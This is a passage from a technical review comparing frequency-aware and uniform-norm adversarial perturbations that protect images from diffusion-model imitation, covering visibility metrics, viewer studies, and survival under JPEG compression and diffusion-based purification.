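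Such networks could also use bounds based on human vision. WaveGuard's last layer computes δ = ε·tanh(r), where r is the network's raw output. If the layer produced DCT coefficients instead, one could replace ε with a separate bound for each frequency, as in DCT-Shield, and then transform the result back into pixels. The network would learn to work within those bounds during training, with almost no extra computation per picture.

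## Comparison with uniform-norm attacks on image generators

The IMPASTO, VCPro and DCT-Shield papers all report that their perturbations are harder to see than those of protectors with a uniform-norm budget, such as PhotoGuard and Anti-DreamBooth. Whether this makes them better methods depends on what the comparison holds constant, because weakening a perturbation also makes it harder to see.

### Three fair tests

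Every protector has a strength setting. A higher setting does more damage to the generator's output but makes δ easier to see, so each method traces a curve of damage against visibility. One can compare two methods fairly in three ways:

- Equal pixel budget: give both the same ε, and report damage as well as visibility.
- Equal visibility: adjust the strengths until people find both perturbations equally hard to see, and compare the damage.
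- Equal effect: adjust the strengths until both do the same damage, and compare the visibility.

These tests can rank the same two methods differently. The figures below are invented. Visibility is in JNDs, and damage is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| ε | Uniform-norm attack: visibility, damage | Frequency-aware attack: visibility, damage |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 2, 20 | 1, 16 |
| 8/255 | 4, 40 | 2, 32 |
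| 16/255 | 8, 60 | 4, 45 |
| 32/255 | 16, 75 | 8, 50 |

With the same budget, the uniform attack always does more damage but is twice as visible. At an equal visibility of 4 JNDs, the frequency-aware attack does more damage (45 compared with 40). At 8 JNDs, the uniform attack does more (60 compared with 50), because the frequency-aware attack is close to the most damage its frequency bands allow. The frequency-aware attack is therefore better for a protector who needs a damage of 40, which it reaches at about 3.2 JNDs instead of 4, but the uniform attack is better for one who needs 60.

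Curves from real experiments can cross too. Park and colleagues ran PGD on paintings with two different losses at the same five budgets. Both losses steer the denoising error towards that of a target picture, but one measures how closely the errors match, while the other measures only movement in the right direction. At 2/255, imitations had a style similarity of 0.397 with the exact-match loss and 0.428 with the directional loss, compared with 0.414 for unprotected paintings. Lower scores mean better protection. At 8/255, the scores were 0.359 and 0.248. The difference at 2/255 is small and may be chance, but someone who tested only at that budget would have picked the wrong loss for a larger budget.

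### Equal pixel budget

Mi and colleagues compared VCPro with Anti-DreamBooth at 8/255 on two sets of face photographs. They used a trained network called LIQE to score the overall image quality of the imitations from 1 (bad) to 5 (perfect), and scored the faces separately. Lower quality means better protection. In each pair of scores, the first is for Textual Inversion and the second is for DreamBooth.

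| Photographs | Protection | FID, protected vs original | SSIM | Whole-image quality | Face quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | none | – | – | 3.61, 3.95 | 0.24, 0.38 |
| VGGFace2 | Anti-DreamBooth | 96.2 | 0.82 | 1.18, 1.03 | 0.05, 0.26 |
| VGGFace2 | VCPro | 27.0 | 0.90 | 2.31, 2.06 | 0.03, 0.21 |
| CelebA-HQ | none | – | – | 4.40, 4.84 | 0.41, 0.63 |
| CelebA-HQ | Anti-DreamBooth | 78.5 | 0.86 | 1.81, 1.04 | 0.28, 0.44 |
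| CelebA-HQ | VCPro | 16.2 | 0.95 | 2.61, 2.62 | 0.09, 0.44 |

VCPro changes the photographs less than Anti-DreamBooth does by both visibility measures. It also does much less damage to the generated image as a whole but degrades the face at least as much, which is the purpose of its regional loss. Someone who only wants their face degraded would prefer VCPro, while someone who wants the whole picture ruined would prefer Anti-DreamBooth.

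Anti-DreamBooth changes images much more than VCPro does under the same budget. On VGGFace2, the root-mean-square change, calculated from PSNR, is about 6.1 levels for Anti-DreamBooth and 4.4 for VCPro. On CelebA-HQ, the values are about 5.3 and 2.8. VCPro's mask and its search for the smallest adequate perturbation both contribute to its lower FID, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty on coarse changes.

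The choice of loss can also matter greatly at equal ε. Park and colleagues tested their protective diffusion model and nine older methods on faces, all at 12/255. Their identity score combines how often a face appears in the imitations with how well it matches the person. It was 0.443 without protection and ranged from 0.061 to 0.498 with it, so one method gave no protection. LPIPS between the protected and original photographs ranged from 0.174 to 0.244. Visibility and effect therefore varied even though every method used the same kind of limit and the same budget. If a frequency-aware method and a uniform-norm method use different losses, a comparison between them may mostly reflect the difference in losses.

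### Equal visibility

Mi and colleagues also ran VCPro at other budgets, which allows a rough comparison at equal PSNR. VCPro at 16/255 and Anti-DreamBooth at 8/255 have nearly the same PSNR on VGGFace2 (32.6 and 32.4 dB) and the same SSIM (0.82). Averaged over the two imitation methods, face quality is 0.09 for VCPro and about 0.16 for Anti-DreamBooth, while whole-image quality is 1.84 and 1.11. As at equal budgets, VCPro damages the face more and the rest of the image less.

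A version of Anti-DreamBooth that changes only the masked region comes closer to VCPro. It has no frequency term, but at 8/255 its PSNR (35.2 dB) and SSIM (0.90) nearly equal VCPro's. Whole-image quality was slightly lower than with VCPro (2.03 compared with 2.05), which means slightly better protection, but face quality was higher (0.23 compared with 0.10). A mask alone therefore provides much of VCPro's gain in PSNR and SSIM over ordinary Anti-DreamBooth. VCPro still has the lower FID (27.0 compared with 41.3), and its frequency penalty might explain that part of its advantage.

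Ahn and colleagues matched IMPASTO to its rivals by DISTS, a learned measure of image difference. On paintings, adding IMPASTO improved protection, raising the FID between imitations and originals from 277.6 to 286.9 for PhotoGuard and from 269.0 to 276.6 for AdvDM. On cartoons, the gains were 6.6 and 2.4. But the cartoons with IMPASTO were further from the originals than those without it by two other learned measures, PieAPP and TOPIQ. By these measures, IMPASTO made the changes to cartoons more visible, so its gains there may be partly due to a stronger perturbation.

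IMPASTO's maps adjust strength from place to place but don't limit the frequencies of δ, so these results support perceptual weighting in general more than frequency-aware limits. A better loss can have a similar effect without any model of the eye. Park and colleagues scaled down their model's perturbations until LPIPS on faces fell to 0.191, below PhotoGuard's 0.226, and the identity score was still lower, at 0.084 compared with 0.151.

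### Equal effect

DCT-Shield limits JPEG steps instead of pixel values, so one can't give it the same ε as a uniform-norm attack. Bala and colleagues compared it with PhotoGuard at 16/255 using InstructPix2Pix, a version of Stable Diffusion that edits a picture according to a written instruction. They selected 150 pictures from a test set of 700, keeping those that the model edits reliably. The damage happened to be almost equal:

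| Measure | DCT-Shield | PhotoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS between edits of protected and original (higher = more disruption) | 0.684 | 0.679 |
| FID, protected vs original (lower = less visible) | 35.0 | 57.8 |
| Viewers' rating of similarity to the original, 1 to 5 | 4.22 | 3.96 |
| PSNR | 27.6 dB | 28.3 dB |
| SSIM | 0.822 | 0.829 |

PhotoGuard scores slightly better on PSNR and SSIM, while DCT-Shield scores better on FID and with the viewers. We would expect this from premise 1 if DCT-Shield puts its energy where people don't notice it. Its δ has about 17% more energy than PhotoGuard's, so a weaker perturbation can't explain its higher rating, although it could explain VCPro's. A more efficient loss is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have allowed a smaller δ for the same damage.

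Of the three methods, DCT-Shield therefore provides the best evidence that shaping δ by frequency helps against a generator. Its advantage is modest, at 0.26 points on a five-point scale, and could also come from colour, since the chroma steps allow up to four fifths of the total energy. Testing luma-only and chroma-only versions, each matched to PhotoGuard in damage, would separate the effect of frequency from that of colour.

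Bala and colleagues also compared methods over several budgets, which is better than using a single setting because methods can then be compared at equal visibility. DCT-Shield's strength depends on the JPEG quality at which it works, and lowering that quality from 95 to 90 roughly doubles the quantization steps and so the allowed change. The ranking of methods still depends on how visibility is measured. Going by the two results above, PhotoGuard would be ahead if visibility were measured by PSNR, but DCT-Shield would be ahead if it were measured by viewers' ratings.

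For inpainting, *Supplementary for DCT-Shield* reports a smaller test with 56 pictures and three prompts for each. The masked version of DCT-Shield, computed for an older inpainting model, scored an edit LPIPS of 0.527 on Stable Diffusion Inpainting 2.0. PhotoGuard scored 0.506, and four other methods scored between 0.477 and 0.502. Part of this lead may come from the mask, which raised DCT-Shield's score from 0.532 to 0.547 on the older model.

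In their main comparison, Ahn and colleagues adjusted the strength of five protectors until each gave about the same protection with and without IMPASTO. At these settings, adding IMPASTO lowered DISTS by 0.013 to 0.032 on paintings and by 0.010 to 0.043 on cartoons, so it made every protector less visible. One row of their table looks unreliable, because four of the six scores for AdvDM with IMPASTO on cartoons are identical to those for PhotoGuard with IMPASTO, probably through a copying error. On face photographs, adding IMPASTO to AdvDM lowered its protection FID by 3 to 5 points, so the protection there wasn't quite equal.

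Protection also varies widely between pictures, which averages don't show. When Ahn and colleagues measured PhotoGuard's protection of 20 artworks one by one, some imitations were no worse than those made from unprotected originals. Two methods can therefore have the same average effect but protect different pictures, and an artist posting a single painting can't rely on the average.

### What the visibility scores miss

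PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID give conflicting results for these methods because they measure different things. In *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested 34 measures the way a vision experiment tests a human observer. They gave each measure pairs of images, one with a faint pattern and one without, and varied the pattern's contrast and frequency. A good measure should give the same score to all patterns at the human threshold, the same higher score to all patterns at twice the threshold, and so on. They expressed how closely each measure met this standard as a correlation, with 1 as the best possible value. To measure masking, they repeated the test with a grating or random noise in the background.

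| Measure | Plain background | Grating as background | Noise as background |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| SSIM at several scales (MS-SSIM) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| DISTS | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| TOPIQ | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The human thresholds for plain backgrounds come from the castleCSF model. The ColorVideoVDP measure includes the same model, so it had an advantage in the first column.

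PSNR ignores frequency, so it does not improve when a frequency-aware method moves energy to frequencies people are less likely to notice. SSIM is biased against such methods because it responds most to very fine patterns. The single-pixel checkerboard that scored 0.48 earlier is an extreme example. DCT-Shield's slightly lower SSIM may therefore count in its favour, or at least not against it.

LPIPS accounts for masking better than most of the other measures, which makes it useful for foliage, fabric and brushwork. It matches human perception poorly on plain backgrounds because its sensitivity peaks at the wrong frequency, so a method could improve its LPIPS score and still leave grain in a clear sky. DISTS has a similar weakness, and IMPASTO's comparisons depend heavily on DISTS. Both scores are based on network activations, and IMPASTO minimises a version of LPIPS, so its improvement in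 DISTS is not fully independent of what it optimises.

Most of these measures are computed from pixels alone, without information about the screen. Hammou and colleagues had to assume a display with about 60 pixels per degree, and their results would change at another viewing distance. *Enhancing image quality prediction with self-supervised visual masking* (2023) notes that masking also depends on viewing conditions and display size, which most measures don't account for. A fourfold zoom can make a hidden pattern in a protected photograph obvious without changing the photograph's PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS.

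FID was not among the 34 measures, which all compare one image with another. FID compares two sets of images, so a protected set can score well even if some of its pictures look bad. It also describes each picture with about 2,000 network features, so small samples can make it inaccurate. Park and colleagues pooled 320 generated images because they considered 16 too few for such a statistic, while Bala and colleagues had 150 pictures. The original and protected sets contain the same scenes, which should reduce the error from small samples but not remove it.

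FID has a more basic problem as a test of visibility. Its features come from a classifier, and classifiers respond to small changes that people miss, so a high FID may mean only that δ disturbs another network. In VCPro's test on VGGFace2, photographs protected with MetaCloak, a method built to withstand image processing, had an FID of 204.3, more than twice the 96.2 for Anti-DreamBooth. Yet viewers preferred VCPro's photographs to each method's in the same share of votes, 88%. This doesn't prove that the two methods' photographs looked alike, since viewers may just have found both worse than VCPro's.

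### Ratings by viewers

With such imperfect measures, the human studies carry more weight. All three methods have one:

| Method | Participants | Question about visibility |
|---|---|---|
| DCT-Shield | 42 | How similar is the protected picture to the original, from 1 to 5? |
| VCPro | 50 | Which of two protected pictures looks better, or are they tied? |
| IMPASTO | 60 | Which of two protected pictures is better, given the original? |

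Bala and colleagues sent online forms to 50 people, and each of the 42 who answered judged 30 samples. Mi and colleagues collected 2,064 valid votes on visibility, and VCPro won 68% to 96% of them against five rivals. Its narrowest win was against PhotoGuard on VGGFace2. Ahn and colleagues asked each participant eight questions about PhotoGuard and nine about AdvDM, with and without IMPASTO, and report that the answers confirmed IMPASTO's advantage.

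None of the three descriptions specifies the screen, the viewing distance or whether people could zoom in. Participants who filled in an online form on a phone may have seen much less of a fine perturbation than those who used a large monitor. This affects both methods compared in a study, but not equally, because a sharp phone screen hides fine patterns better than coarse ones. The ratings therefore can't show whether DCT-Shield or VCPro keeps its advantage when an artist enlarges a painting to inspect it.

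Mi and colleagues also had viewers compare VCPro's pictures with the unprotected photographs, which helps show whether the perturbation is visible. Preferences between two protected pictures can't show this. On VGGFace2, viewers preferred the original in 64% of votes, called a tie in 25% and preferred VCPro's version in 11%. On CelebA-HQ, the figures were 77%, 19% and 4%. Viewers would not have preferred the original so much more often if they had been unable to see the perturbation. VCPro is thus less visible than its rivals at 8/255 but still visible in many photographs. A study with identical pairs as a control, like the one for the chroma-shift attack on classifiers, would measure visibility more precisely.

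Mi and colleagues also asked whether imitations looked synthetic. Under DreamBooth on VGGFace2, people recognised as synthetic 97.4% of imitations made from photographs protected by VCPro and 100% of those made from photographs protected by Anti-DreamBooth, so the two methods were nearly equal by this measure. But they report no figure for imitations of unprotected photographs. People might have recognised many of those as synthetic too, in which case the high percentages would be weak evidence of protection.

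### The case for uniform norms

A uniform norm remains attractive partly because it is simple. Enforcing it takes one line of clipping code and requires no assumptions about the screen, the viewer or the picture. A limit based on the contrast sensitivity function (CSF) requires assumptions about all three, and a wrong guess about viewing distance can make it several times too loose.

A uniform-norm limit also guarantees a maximum change for every pixel. DCT-Shield limits each coefficient, but 64 luma coefficients contribute to every pixel. With the standard JPEG table at quality 95, some pixels could change by more than 40 levels in luma alone if every coefficient reached its limit and all the contributions to that pixel had the same sign. That is very unlikely by chance, but an optimiser doesn't set the signs at random, and only a separate pixel limit would rule it out.

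The guarantee can serve as a safeguard alongside a perceptual limit, though it doesn't make δ invisible. VCPro and IMPASTO use it this way, keeping a uniform budget and adding their penalties or maps on top. In VCPro, raising ε from 8 to 16 levels still increased the root-mean-square change from about 4.4 to 6.0 and lowered the whole-image quality of the imitations from 2.19 to 1.84, so the protection became stronger but also easier to see.

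A shared ε also makes results from different laboratories easier to compare, or at least to reproduce, which is partly why new work still uses it. Park and colleagues gave their protective diffusion model and all nine baselines the same limit, then reported LPIPS and PSNR and ran a second comparison at reduced strength. They included no viewer ratings, but combining a shared limit with a visibility check is fairer than using either alone.

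### Which generators the tests used

Nearly all these scores come from old models. Mi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Ahn and colleagues mainly used version 1.5, with some example images from version 2.1 and an early transformer-based generator. Bala and colleagues used InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion Inpainting 1.0 and 2.0. All of these date from 2022. Among the frequency-aware methods described earlier, Anti-I2V is an exception because it was tested on newer video models.

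The age of the models matters because each perturbation exploits a particular encoder. Park and colleagues computed protections for faces on Stable Diffusion 1.5, then used SDXL, a 2023 successor with a different autoencoder, to imitate the protected faces. The identity score was 0.662 without protection and 0.685 to 0.701 with five older uniform-norm methods, so those methods gave no protection. The protective diffusion model lowered the score to 0.461. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the older methods kept most of their effect.

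DCT-Shield, VCPro and IMPASTO have no comparable scores on SDXL. Their limits control how visible the perturbations are, and should do so whichever generator is attacked. The damage may not transfer to another generator, since its encoder may keep different fine patterns or none at all. A frequency-aware method that is more effective than PhotoGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5 could therefore be less effective on a newer model, even though its perturbations would be no more visible.

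## Whether the perturbation survives compression and denoising

Premise 3 is that the perturbation is still in the image when the model reads it. But websites often compress and resize pictures before an editor gets them, and an editor who suspects that a picture is protected can try to remove the perturbation. Researchers call processing that removes a perturbation "purification". It includes both compression with codecs such as JPEG and generative denoising, which rebuilds the picture to look more like a typical one.

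### Rounding in JPEG

JPEG's rounding steps are generally largest for the patterns that people see least, so a perturbation that relies on the same weakness of the eye has its energy where the rounding is coarsest. If a coefficient of the picture is X, the perturbation adds Δ and the rounding step is s, the change left after compression is

s·[ round((X + Δ)/s) − round(X/s) ]

In a smooth area X is close to zero, and the change vanishes if |Δ| is less than s/2. In a detailed area X can lie anywhere between two multiples of s, so a change smaller than s crosses a rounding boundary with probability |Δ|/s. When it does, it becomes a full step, so the surviving change equals Δ on average. The errors in individual coefficients are roughly random, and random changes affect a model much less than optimised ones.

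Rounding can therefore erase δ from a sky but leave much of its effect in foliage, where masking also hides δ best. Premises 1 and 3 don't conflict there, although even in foliage, many fine-detail coefficients are close to zero.

Uniform-norm perturbations also lose much of their fine detail. If δ changes luma by 8 levels at every pixel and spreads its energy evenly over the 64 patterns of each block, each coefficient typically changes by 8 too. With the standard table at quality 75, half a quantization step is larger than 8 for 43 of the 64 patterns, including all 16 of the finest.

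### DCT-Shield after compression

DCT-Shield measures its changes to a picture in JPEG quantization steps. Bala and colleagues set the limit on these changes to at least one step because a smaller change may not alter the rounded value. A full-step change moves the value to the next multiple of the step, so it survives if someone compresses the protected picture again with the same steps. Because higher quality settings use smaller steps, Bala and colleagues expect a picture protected at one quality to be largely unaffected by JPEG at any higher quality.

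In a coefficient that was zero, a full-step change survives until the new step is twice the old one. Steps are roughly proportional to 200 − 2q, where q is the quality, so one can work out what remains:

| Picture protected at quality | Saved at 95 | Saved at 85 | Saved at 75 | Saved at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | all | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| 90 | all | 1.5 times the change | nothing | nothing |
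| 85 | all | all | 1.7 times the change | nothing |
| 80 | all | 0.75 times the change | 1.25 times the change | 1.75 times the change |

Compression can strengthen a change by rounding anything above half a quantization step up to a full step. But many of DCT-Shield's changes are smaller than a full step, and those disappear sooner than larger ones.

Bala and colleagues compressed protected pictures at qualities 65, 75, 85 and 95, edited them, and compared the results with edits of the originals. Measured by LPIPS, DCT-Shield disrupted the edits more than rival methods at 16/255 across this range. The paper plots these results without exact figures. Its example pictures use the luma-only variant, protected at quality 85. By the calculation above, that variant should lose its changes in flat areas at quality 65 but keep part of their effect in detailed ones.

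This durability makes the perturbation more visible. Lowering the JPEG quality from 95 to 85 roughly triples the quantization steps. For the four luma patterns and desktop monitor described earlier, this raises a full-step change to one pattern from 0.5–0.8 times its visibility threshold to about 1.5–2.5 times. A perturbation that survives moderate compression in a smooth area is therefore visible there.

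Bala and colleagues also cropped and enlarged the pictures, and separately applied an image filter called AdvClean. Enlarging shifts δ off the 8×8 grid, so the argument about whole steps no longer applies. DCT-Shield still did better than its rivals, except that its FID after the filter was only comparable to theirs. The main paper includes no test of a generative denoiser.

### Generative denoising

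Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, describe how a diffusion model can purify an image. It first mixes the altered image x′ with random noise η:

x(t) = √α·x′ + √(1 − α)·η

As the noise grows, α falls from 1 towards 0 and the noise overwhelms small adversarial patterns. When the model then removes the noise step by step, it fills in detail that is likely in natural images, which rarely includes the lost pattern.

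Fine perturbations should suffer most. In photographs, power falls roughly with the square of spatial frequency, whereas the added noise has the same power at every frequency, so it hides fine detail first. The best linear denoiser multiplies each frequency f by

P(f) / (P(f) + N)

where P(f) is the typical power of photographs and N is the power of the noise. It weakens δ by the same factor. Suppose a photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 60 levels and the noise has one of 43. About 93% of the amplitude of δ then remains at 1/16 of a cycle per pixel, 47% at 1/4 and 18% at 1/2. Diffusion models are not linear and can remove much more, but they should also remove fine patterns first.

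Coarse perturbations do not necessarily survive denoising. Amerehi and Healy attacked three classifiers by changing the strength or phase of an image's Fourier waves, its pixel values, or a combination of these. The perturbations were mainly high-frequency for ResNet-50 and middle- to low-frequency for ViT-B and Swin-B. Denoising restored much of the lost accuracy for all three, and helped ViT-B and Swin-B more than ResNet-50. However, the attacks did not account for the denoiser, and they kept δ as small as possible, whereas a protector with a budget of 16/255 could make it larger.

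Denoising also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, by an average of 8.6% for ResNet-50, 5.6% for ViT-B and 6.8% for Swin-B. Denoising a painting to remove the perturbation probably also removes some genuine brushwork.

### How perturbation energy is spread

*MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on classifiers concentrate their energy at high frequencies, in patterns that vary by attack. This can be consistent with the finding by Bernhard and colleagues that perturbations against an ordinary CIFAR-10 model spread almost evenly over the spectrum. About 80% of an image's frequency components lie above 0.25 cycles per pixel, so even an evenly spread perturbation has most of its energy there.

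The imbalance is even greater relative to the photograph. If an evenly spread δ has 0.1% of the photograph's power at 1/64 of a cycle per pixel, it has about 102% at 1/2 of a cycle per pixel, a 1,024-fold increase.

MANI-Pure, a denoising defence for classifiers, uses this difference. It divides the input's spectrum into bands and gives each band i the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (Mᵢ^γ + c)

where Mᵢ is the average amplitude in the band, γ sets how strongly the weights differ, and c is a small constant. Weak bands, which are usually the fine ones, get the largest weights. MANI-Pure turns the weights into a map with one value per pixel and multiplies the added noise by it. During denoising, a second component called FreqPure keeps the low-frequency amplitudes of the input and takes the high-frequency ones from the generated image.

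Huang and colleagues tested this on 512 CIFAR-10 images with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, reduced accuracy to 0% at 8/255 when there was no defence. Accuracy under the same attack was 85.4% with ordinary diffusion denoising and 92.2% with MANI-Pure. The weighted noise contributed little. Alone, it raised accuracy under PGD from 85.55% to 86.33%, a difference of four images. FreqPure alone raised it to 90.17%, and the two together raised it to 91.02%.

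The weighted noise may help so little because the map only varies its strength across the image. Its average spectrum stays flat, so it doesn't target the weak frequencies. FreqPure's success matters more for protectors, because a purifier that keeps coarse amplitudes from the altered image also keeps any changes δ made to them.

### BlurGuard

Kim and colleagues found a similar mismatch in protective perturbations. Protection methods with an L∞ limit typically made a picture's radially averaged power spectrum deviate from the original's, with a bias towards high frequencies. Their method, BlurGuard, corrects this with a learned blur and a spectral penalty.

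The blur acts on δ, not on the picture:

x′ = x + Σᵣ Mᵣ ∘ G(δ; σᵣ)

Here Mᵣ is 1 inside region r and 0 elsewhere, and G is a Gaussian blur whose width σᵣ is learned separately for each region. The segmentation model Segment Anything finds the regions. A blur of width σ multiplies the amplitude at frequency f by about exp(−2π²σ²f²). If σ is 1 pixel, 93% of the amplitude remains at 1/16 of a cycle per pixel, 29% at 1/4 and about 1% at 1/2. BlurGuard's blur therefore already removes much of what a denoiser would remove.

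The spectral penalty is

L_freq = max over b of | log( P′_b / P_b ) |

where P_b and P′_b are the average power of the original and the protected picture in frequency ring b. It is 0 if the two curves match and log 2 ≈ 0.69 if the worst ring has twice or half its original power.

Kim and colleagues first choose the blur widths to minimise L_freq alone, then freeze them. They next optimise δ, within 16/255, to minimise

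L_adv + 10·L_freq

where L_adv is the encoder attack with a latent of zeros as its target. When they let the protection loss influence the blur widths too, the blur allowed a wider range of frequencies and the perturbation became easier to remove. They also drop the sign function from PGD, because it adds noise to a gradient that the blur has already changed.

The penalty measures only one aspect of naturalness. It averages red, green and blue before computing the spectrum, so it misses colour changes that leave this average unchanged. Because it covers the whole picture at once, it can, like a spectral envelope, permit grain in a clear sky beside foliage unless the sky's own blur width prevents it. The power spectrum also contains no phase, which determines where waves line up to form edges.

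The main test used 80 photographs, edited with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Kim and colleagues applied seven purification methods, including JPEG and several diffusion denoisers, to each protected photograph and counted only the result that kept the least protection. FID here compares edits of the protected photographs with edits of the originals, so a higher FID means more damage. SDS is a less compute-intensive form of diffusion attack.

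| Method | FID before purification | FID after the worst case | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 255.6 | 98.3 | 38% |
| Mist | 233.7 | 91.0 | 39% |
| PhotoGuard | 202.0 | 92.2 | 46% |
| SDS | 189.0 | 91.5 | 48% |
| BlurGuard | 116.2 | 107.9 | 93% |

BlurGuard is the weakest method before purification and the strongest after it. On unpurified pictures, AdvDM does more than twice as much damage as BlurGuard by this measure. The share of the score that survives purification also makes BlurGuard's advantage look larger than its final lead, which is about 10% over AdvDM and based on only 80 photographs. Purification changes an edit even when the picture is unprotected, so part of each score may not come from δ. That part is probably small, because a weaker version of BlurGuard scored only 28.6 after purification.

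BlurGuard also had the highest FID after purification in two other tasks. It scored 162.9 for inpainting, against 133.8 for the best rival, and 138.2 for editing by instruction, against 123.5. The benefit depends on the protection loss. Adding BlurGuard raised the score after purification from 91.0 to 137.9 for Mist, but only from 98.3 to 101.8 for AdvDM.

Ablations show what the blur and the penalty each contribute:

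| Version | SSIM, protected vs original | PSNR | FID after purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur, no penalty (PhotoGuard) | 0.70 | 28.2 dB | 92.2 |
| Penalty only | 0.55 | 32.9 dB | 65.9 |
| Learned blur only | 0.69 | 31.1 dB | 114.0 |
| Fixed blur of 1 pixel, with penalty | 0.77 | 31.6 dB | 94.0 |
| One learned blur for the whole picture, with penalty | 0.94 | 31.1 dB | 96.6 |
| BlurGuard | 0.93 | 31.1 dB | 107.9 |

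The blur makes the perturbation durable. The penalty alone leaves less protection than PhotoGuard. Adding it to the learned blur lowers the final score from 114.0 to 107.9 but raises SSIM from 0.69 to 0.93 at the same PSNR. The comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of the blur and the penalty, because the blur widths in the version with only a learned blur were still chosen by matching the spectrum.

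These results only partly fit Kim and colleagues' explanation that a perturbation lasts longer if it looks natural, because δ survived better without the penalty even though it altered the spectrum more. Moving energy to lower frequencies may matter more than matching the photograph's spectrum.

It is also unclear how well people would rate BlurGuard's pictures, because the main comparison uses computed scores and no viewer ratings. BlurGuard's perturbation has about half the energy of PhotoGuard's, and its LPIPS is 0.21, compared with 0.34 for PhotoGuard. SSIM is too sensitive to very fine patterns, which a blur removes. A blur of 1 pixel more than halves all amplitudes above 0.19 cycles per pixel, or 7.4 cycles per degree on the desktop monitor. The remaining frequencies include those at which people are most sensitive to brightness.

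### Invisible, natural and hard to remove

A perturbation can have any one of these properties without the others:

| Property | What it depends on | Example with only this property |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible to people | the viewer, screen and distance | a faint single-pixel checkerboard on a sharp phone |
| Statistically natural | the statistics that someone checks | a warm tint over a whole photograph |
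| Hard to remove | the processing, and how much of the original is left | an opaque black bar across a face |

The checkerboard produces an obvious spike in the spectrum, and a slight blur removes the pattern. The tint is visible and easy to correct. The bar is visible and unnatural, but no processing can recover the face behind it from that picture alone.

A perturbation that follows the picture's spectrum can still be detectable. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, studied Glaze and Nightshade. Nightshade alters pictures so that generators trained on them learn wrong associations between words and images. Both tools added energy mainly in the directions where the picture's own spectrum was strongest. Glaze's effect on coarse frequencies is less clear, because two analyses of the same picture of a cube disagree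 on whether it raised or lowered them.

Martin and colleagues then used LightShed, an existing detector trained on perturbations from these tools. LightShed estimates δ from the altered picture alone, flags the picture if the estimate contains enough variation, and can subtract the estimate to clean the picture. They report detection rates of 50.0% for Glaze, 93.8% for Nightshade and 100% for the two applied in sequence.

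These rates seem to come from synthetic tests in which Martin and colleagues overlaid noise taken from the tools on a single picture at varying strength, so they probably don't describe ordinary protected pictures. The table that reports them covers six kinds of noise, each tested with six masks at eight strengths, or 48 tests per kind. The percentages match 24, 45 and 48 detections out of 48.

In the same table, LightShed flagged 77.1% of the pictures with plain Gaussian noise, 41.7% when the noise was enlarged twofold, and none when it was enlarged fourfold. Martin and colleagues attribute the drop to the detector's training, which did not include enlarged noise. A detector trained on coarse patterns may therefore catch them.

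Detecting a perturbation is also easier than removing it, because removal requires working out what the original image looked like. LightShed can do both because it has learned the kinds of patterns that particular tools produce.

### The dispute over lasting protection

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) argue that better perturbations cannot solve the problem, because the artist has to choose one before posting the picture. Someone who has saved the picture can later defeat its protection with a purifier or training method that did not exist when the artist posted it. Even if the artist replaces the picture with a better protected one, old copies may remain in archives.

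They tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures by each. For ten prompts per artist, five people compared an imitation based on protected pictures with one based on unprotected pictures. The protection has no measurable effect if people prefer the first in half of all comparisons, and it works well if they almost never prefer it.

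Against Glaze, the rate was already 30% when the researchers used a common training script without purification. They estimate that Glaze's original evaluation implied a rate of at most 10%. The most effective purification method, which combined existing tools, had a median rate of at least 40% for each of the three protections. It worked about equally well for historical and contemporary artists, at 42.2% and 43.5%.

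When Hönig and colleagues picked the best of four methods for each prompt, the imitations beat those from unprotected pictures. That comparison favours the imitator, because the unprotected pictures got only one attempt. The single-method results avoid this problem, and they come from people's judgements instead of image scores. But the judges were not artists, and protection varied considerably between the ten artists, so some artists kept much more protection than the medians suggest.

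Hönig and colleagues found Glaze 2.0 ineffective against their methods. After they disclosed their results, Glaze's developers released version 2.1, which targets those methods. Hönig and colleagues answer that pictures protected with earlier versions remain exposed, and that attackers can adapt to the new version too.

Kim and colleagues tested BlurGuard against seven purification methods, including the one that had worked best for Hönig and colleagues, and it kept most of its measured effect. They also give a theoretical argument about an ideal purifier, which uses the exact probability of every possible image to return the most likely one close to the protected picture. This purifier can recover the original if the original is more likely than the protected picture. If the protected picture is at least as likely, the purifier has no basis for selecting the original over it.

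If a protector could meet that condition, later advances in purification would not matter. BlurGuard doesn't come close to guaranteeing it, since it controls only the power spectrum. Meeting the condition also wouldn't guarantee protection against a generator with a different encoder, such as SDXL, where older protections failed without any purification. BlurGuard's perturbations for Stable Diffusion 1.4 did work on version 2.1, but the two models are closely related.

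A protector may also accept a perturbation that can be removed, because it still prevents some misuse by people who make no effort to remove it. Hönig and colleagues object that purification takes little skill, and that artists who trust a weak tool may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. The value of partial protection therefore depends partly on whether its users know its limits.

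Li and colleagues' anti-tamper protection uses the hidden message mentioned earlier to detect purification rather than survive it. An online service reads the message before it fine-tunes a generator on someone's pictures, and refuses the request if purification has damaged the message. If the message is intact, so is the protective perturbation, which spoils the result. Li and colleagues report a 100% protection success rate against attacks that use purification.

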